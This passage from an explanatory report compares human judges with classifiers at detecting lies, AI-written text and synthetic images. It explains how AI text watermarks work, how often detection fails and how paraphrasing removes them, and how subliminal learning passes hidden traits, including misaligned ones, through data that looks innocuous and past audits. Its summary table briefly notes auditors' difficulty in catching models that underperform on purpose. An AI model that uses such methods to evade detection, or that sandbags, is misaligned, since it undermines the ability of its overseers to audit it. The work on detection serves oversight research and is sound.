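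n = 15.7/d²

examples of each kind, where d is the strength of the cue. The typical behavioural cue to lying has d = 0.10, which works out at about 1,570 lies and 1,570 truths, all correctly labelled. The amount of detail in an alibi has d = 0.94 and needs only about 18 of each. A police officer could learn the second cue from experience, but would have to keep careful records for years to learn the first.

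The same arithmetic limits classifiers. With the 62 holiday transcripts, a researcher could reliably find only cues of about d = 0.7 or more.

Telling AI text from human text is easier to learn than telling synthetic X-rays from real ones. Some of the cues in AI text are strong, and people who use chatbots often know which texts a machine wrote, whereas nobody normally tells radiologists which X-rays are fake.

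People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who was proud of sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients. An editor who rejects every submission containing the word "delve" has a similar problem if nobody tells them who wrote the rejected pieces, because each rejection feels like a success.

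This is one reason confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein note that people feel confident when the information in front of them is consistent, even if it is flimsy. Readers who seldom used language models were almost as confident about the AI articles as frequent users were.

Good judges may also be unable to explain how they reach their judgments. The neonatal nurses couldn't at first, so researchers asked them about particular babies and worked out the cues from their answers. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The people who were good at detecting AI text wrote down lists of clues, but the lists did little to help GPT-4o or o1 with disguised articles. Interviews about particular articles might have revealed more clues.

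### Weights, thresholds and warnings

Researchers have isolated inconsistency better than any other condition, by replacing judges with models of their own judgments. Goldberg found that such models outperformed the judges, and Kahneman and Klein see no plausible explanation other than the judges' inconsistency. The gain is usually small, though, and it depends on the judges having useful cues, which the trained readers of the holiday stories seem to have lacked.

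A sensible threshold seems to improve accuracy about as much as a modest increase in skill. A fixed cutoff added nearly five percentage points to the accuracy of people who judged lies by detail alone, and a better threshold would have helped the four radiologists who looked at chest X-rays by about the same amount. But a new threshold can't help judges who can't tell the cases apart, such as the people who read statements about next week's plans.

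The evidence on warnings and time is weaker. Specialists who expected plagiarism found a copied method that earlier reviewers had missed, but those reviewers were also doing a different job. None of these experiments compared similar groups with and without a warning. Extra time doesn't always let people match the models, since contractors who spent most of an hour on each program still found fewer bugs.

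The doctors' poor results with AI drafts may have less to do with either. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some of a professional's tasks but not others that look similar. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Diagnosing a patient and checking an existing diagnosis could be another such pair.

### Watermarked text

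Some signals are far too thinly spread for a reader to notice, even though a program can detect them with near certainty. A watermark in AI text is a signal of this kind, which the developer adds on purpose. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple version:

1. Before the model picks a token, a program uses the previous token and a secret rule to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, called green and red.
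2. The program adds a small bonus to the model's score for every green token, so the model picks green somewhat more often. If only one word makes sense, the bonus hardly matters.
3. To check a text later, anyone who knows the rule can recreate the split at each token and count the green ones. They don't need the language model.

A person who knows nothing of the rule will use green tokens about half the time. If s of the T tokens are green, the evidence for a watermark is

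z = (s − T/2)/√(T/4)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose 60% of the tokens are green, counting one token per word for simplicity.

| Words | Green words | z | Probability of a z this high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1.4 | About 1 in 13 |
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | About 1 in 430 |
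| 400 | 240 | 4.0 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 6.3 | About 1 in 8 billion |

At a constant 60%, z equals 0.2 × √T, so each word is a cue with a strength of d = 0.2, and these cues combine like independent cues to lying. Individual cues to lying are about half as strong, but the larger difference is that a long text contains a thousand cues, while a liar gives perhaps a few dozen, many of which overlap.

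A reader notices nothing, because any one green word is an ordinary choice. Long practice wouldn't help either, because the split between green and red words changes at every token. For example, "small" might be green after "the" and red after "a". Someone who knew the rule could do the count by hand, so the detector's advantage comes from having the rule, not from subtler judgment. This comparison isn't fair by the standard that Dawes and his co-authors set, because the reader and the detector don't have the same data.

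The bonus can be large enough to make detection work on short texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated texts of 200 tokens, of which about 160 were green on average. With a threshold of z = 4, they detected 98.4% of these texts, with an expected false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. In most of the texts they missed, the model had little choice of words, for example because it was reciting something it had memorised. The false-positive rate is calculated as if each token's colour were independent of the others. A human text that repeats a phrase such as "Barack Obama" many times could get a high score by accident, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

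### Human ratings of SynthID-Text

Google uses a more elaborate watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains that it works like a knockout tournament. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. A secret random function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, and the higher value wins, with ties settled at random. The winners are paired again and scored by a second function, and so on until one token is left. Watermarked text therefore has unusually high values on these functions, and the detector averages them over the whole text.

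The team compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark to check that it didn't harm the answers. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raters also compared pairs of answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

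These people were judging quality, and nobody asked them to find the watermark. The stronger reason to think they couldn't have found it is mathematical. In the version that Google tested, any single response is exactly as likely with the watermark as without it, averaged over all possible secret keys. A reader who doesn't have the key and sees one response has no cue to work with, however skilled that reader is. (Dathathri and colleagues do say that repeated responses to the same prompt become somewhat less varied.)

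Later tests have found that the detector has limits too. At a 1% false-positive rate, *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) found that watermark detection improved with length for prose but stayed near chance for code at every length. Code often leaves the model no choice about what to write next, and between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports worse results. Its SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 texts that had no watermark (5.4%), including a standard sentence from typing tests. Of 30 watermarked texts, 24 scored too close to the threshold for a clear result. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. Watermark detectors also can't identify AI text from developers who don't use watermarks, so classifiers that look for other signs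 of AI writing are still necessary.

### Traits hidden in training data

Sometimes neither human readers nor the usual software finds the signal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. This transfer, called subliminal learning, can also pass on worse traits, including misaligned behaviour.

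Inspection can catch the obvious traces. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a teacher model with a liking for lions generated lists of names. A second language model filtered the lists, and "lionel" and "leo" were among the names it removed most often. A person would probably have spotted those too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes what survives this kind of filtering as "not legibly encoded" in the data.

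Software that examines the data also has trouble. Data attribution estimates how much each training example influences a model's behaviour, so it should be good at finding the responsible examples. But the full title of *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) includes the answer "Not Reliably" after the question.

One reason may be that the numbers carry the trait only in relation to a particular model. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows, the teacher and student start as the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that the student copies the teacher's individual activations rather than a broader meaning. A person who searches the numbers for a connection to cats is then looking for the wrong kind of cue.

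Methods that test how the data change a model have been more successful. The text-optimization method, SALVE, identified the teacher's trait in mixed datasets whenever the data still changed the student. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested an auditor given only the finished student and some comparison students with no trait. Its AUC for traits that show up as a preference for certain words was 0.999 on one family of models and 0.996 on another. The auditor could not detect, identify or block a behaviour carried in the body of the network instead of its vocabulary, and readers of the data fail on that behaviour too.

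The effect is still somewhat uncertain. It doesn't appear consistently across models, and the title of the LoRA paper attributes it to one common method of fine-tuning, in which developers train a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't publish the service's details, so outsiders can't easily check that explanation there.

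### When classifiers fail

Kahneman and Klein also say that an algorithm needs the right variables, a reliable outcome to fit them to, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and conditions that won't change soon. Most of the classifier failures in this report happened because one of these was missing.

**A new generator** can make detection less accurate. A standard network that was almost perfect on CT images from one generator did little better than guessing on images from most others. Dathathri and colleagues warn that classifiers for AI text need regular retraining because they depend on differences between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve. People can also get worse when the model changes, as Russell's Reader 3 did, but the other four readers on the panel hardly did.

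With **few labelled examples**, a formula can still work if it weights its cues equally and those cues are already known, as Dawes showed with about a hundred students. Equal weights can't help much when the researcher still has to discover which of 128 language features matter.

**Labels confounded with source** make the outcome unreliable, because the classifier learns to recognise where an example came from. The problem is hard to notice because the classifier does very well in testing. The hotel reviews are the most likely example. A classifier was much less accurate on plans for the next week, where liars and truth-tellers came from the same group, though the two studies also differed in topic and method.

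People can do better than a classifier when a case depends on **a rare decisive fact** that nobody put in the formula. For example, a specialist recognised the earlier paper behind the "resonance graph". Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case is abnormal as a mark of expertise, but they add that people are much worse at telling which of their own intuitions to trust. This suggests letting a person overrule a classifier when there is a fact to check, such as that the London Underground doesn't go to Stansted, but not when a statement merely feels honest.

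### The cases side by side

The table lists the main comparisons and the condition that best explains each gap. An asterisk marks an explanation that no experiment in this report has tested separately from other factors.

| Case | Who judged | Human result | Classifier result | Same items? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 29 clinicians | Correlation of 0.28 | 0.46 | Yes | Poor weights, and a little inconsistency |
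| Suspected blood clots (Wells score) | Doctors | 69% caught, 70% cleared | 68% caught, 72% cleared | Yes | No real gap at similar thresholds |
| Invented hotel reviews | Three students | 53% to 62% | 90% | Partly | Labels confounded with source* |
| Plans for next week | Unaided members of the public | 50% | 69% | Yes | Weak cues* |
| Holiday stories | 36 briefly trained readers | 59% | 67% | Yes | Cues outside the readers' checklist* |
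| AI articles | Five frequent users | 91% each, 99.7% by vote | 98% (Pangram) | Yes | Long exposure* |
| AI texts in ten genres | 214 people | 59% | 88% | Yes | Little exposure or feedback* |
| Synthetic medical images | One specialist per field | 69% to 74% | 90% to 96% | Yes | Labelled practice and pixel-level cues* |
| Sandbagging models | One team of auditors | 1 of 5 right, then 2 of 5 | No probe with a preset cutoff | – | No reliable picture of normal behaviour* |
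| Errors in replies to patients | 20 doctors | At most 35% caught each error | None tested | – | No known warning, or reliance on the draft* |
| Bugs added to code | Paid contractors | Fewer found | More found, with more false alarms | Yes | Different thresholds for reporting a problem* |
| Copied research methods | 13 specialists | 12 confirmed cases | 0 or 1 of the 12 | Only cases people had found | A decisive fact outside the text* |
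| Watermarked text | Raters of quality | No preference | 98.4% of 200-token texts | No, and different watermarks | A secret key and many tiny cues |
| Traits in training data | Readers of the data | Nothing legible after filtering | AUC above 0.99 for word preferences, failure on another behaviour | No | The cue lies in the data's effect on a model* |

The first row is unusually informative because Goldberg's design separates two causes of the gap between the clinicians and the fitted formula. A model of the clinicians recovers 0.03 of the 0.18 difference by being consistent, and better weights supply the other 0.15. The watermark result needs no experiment to explain it, because it follows from how developers build watermarks.

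In other comparisons, several conditions change at once. For example, the five frequent users and the 214 ordinary readers differed in experience, but they also read different texts by different models. For medical images, letting specialists practise on the detector's labelled training set, with feedback, would show how much practice could narrow the gap between them and the detector.
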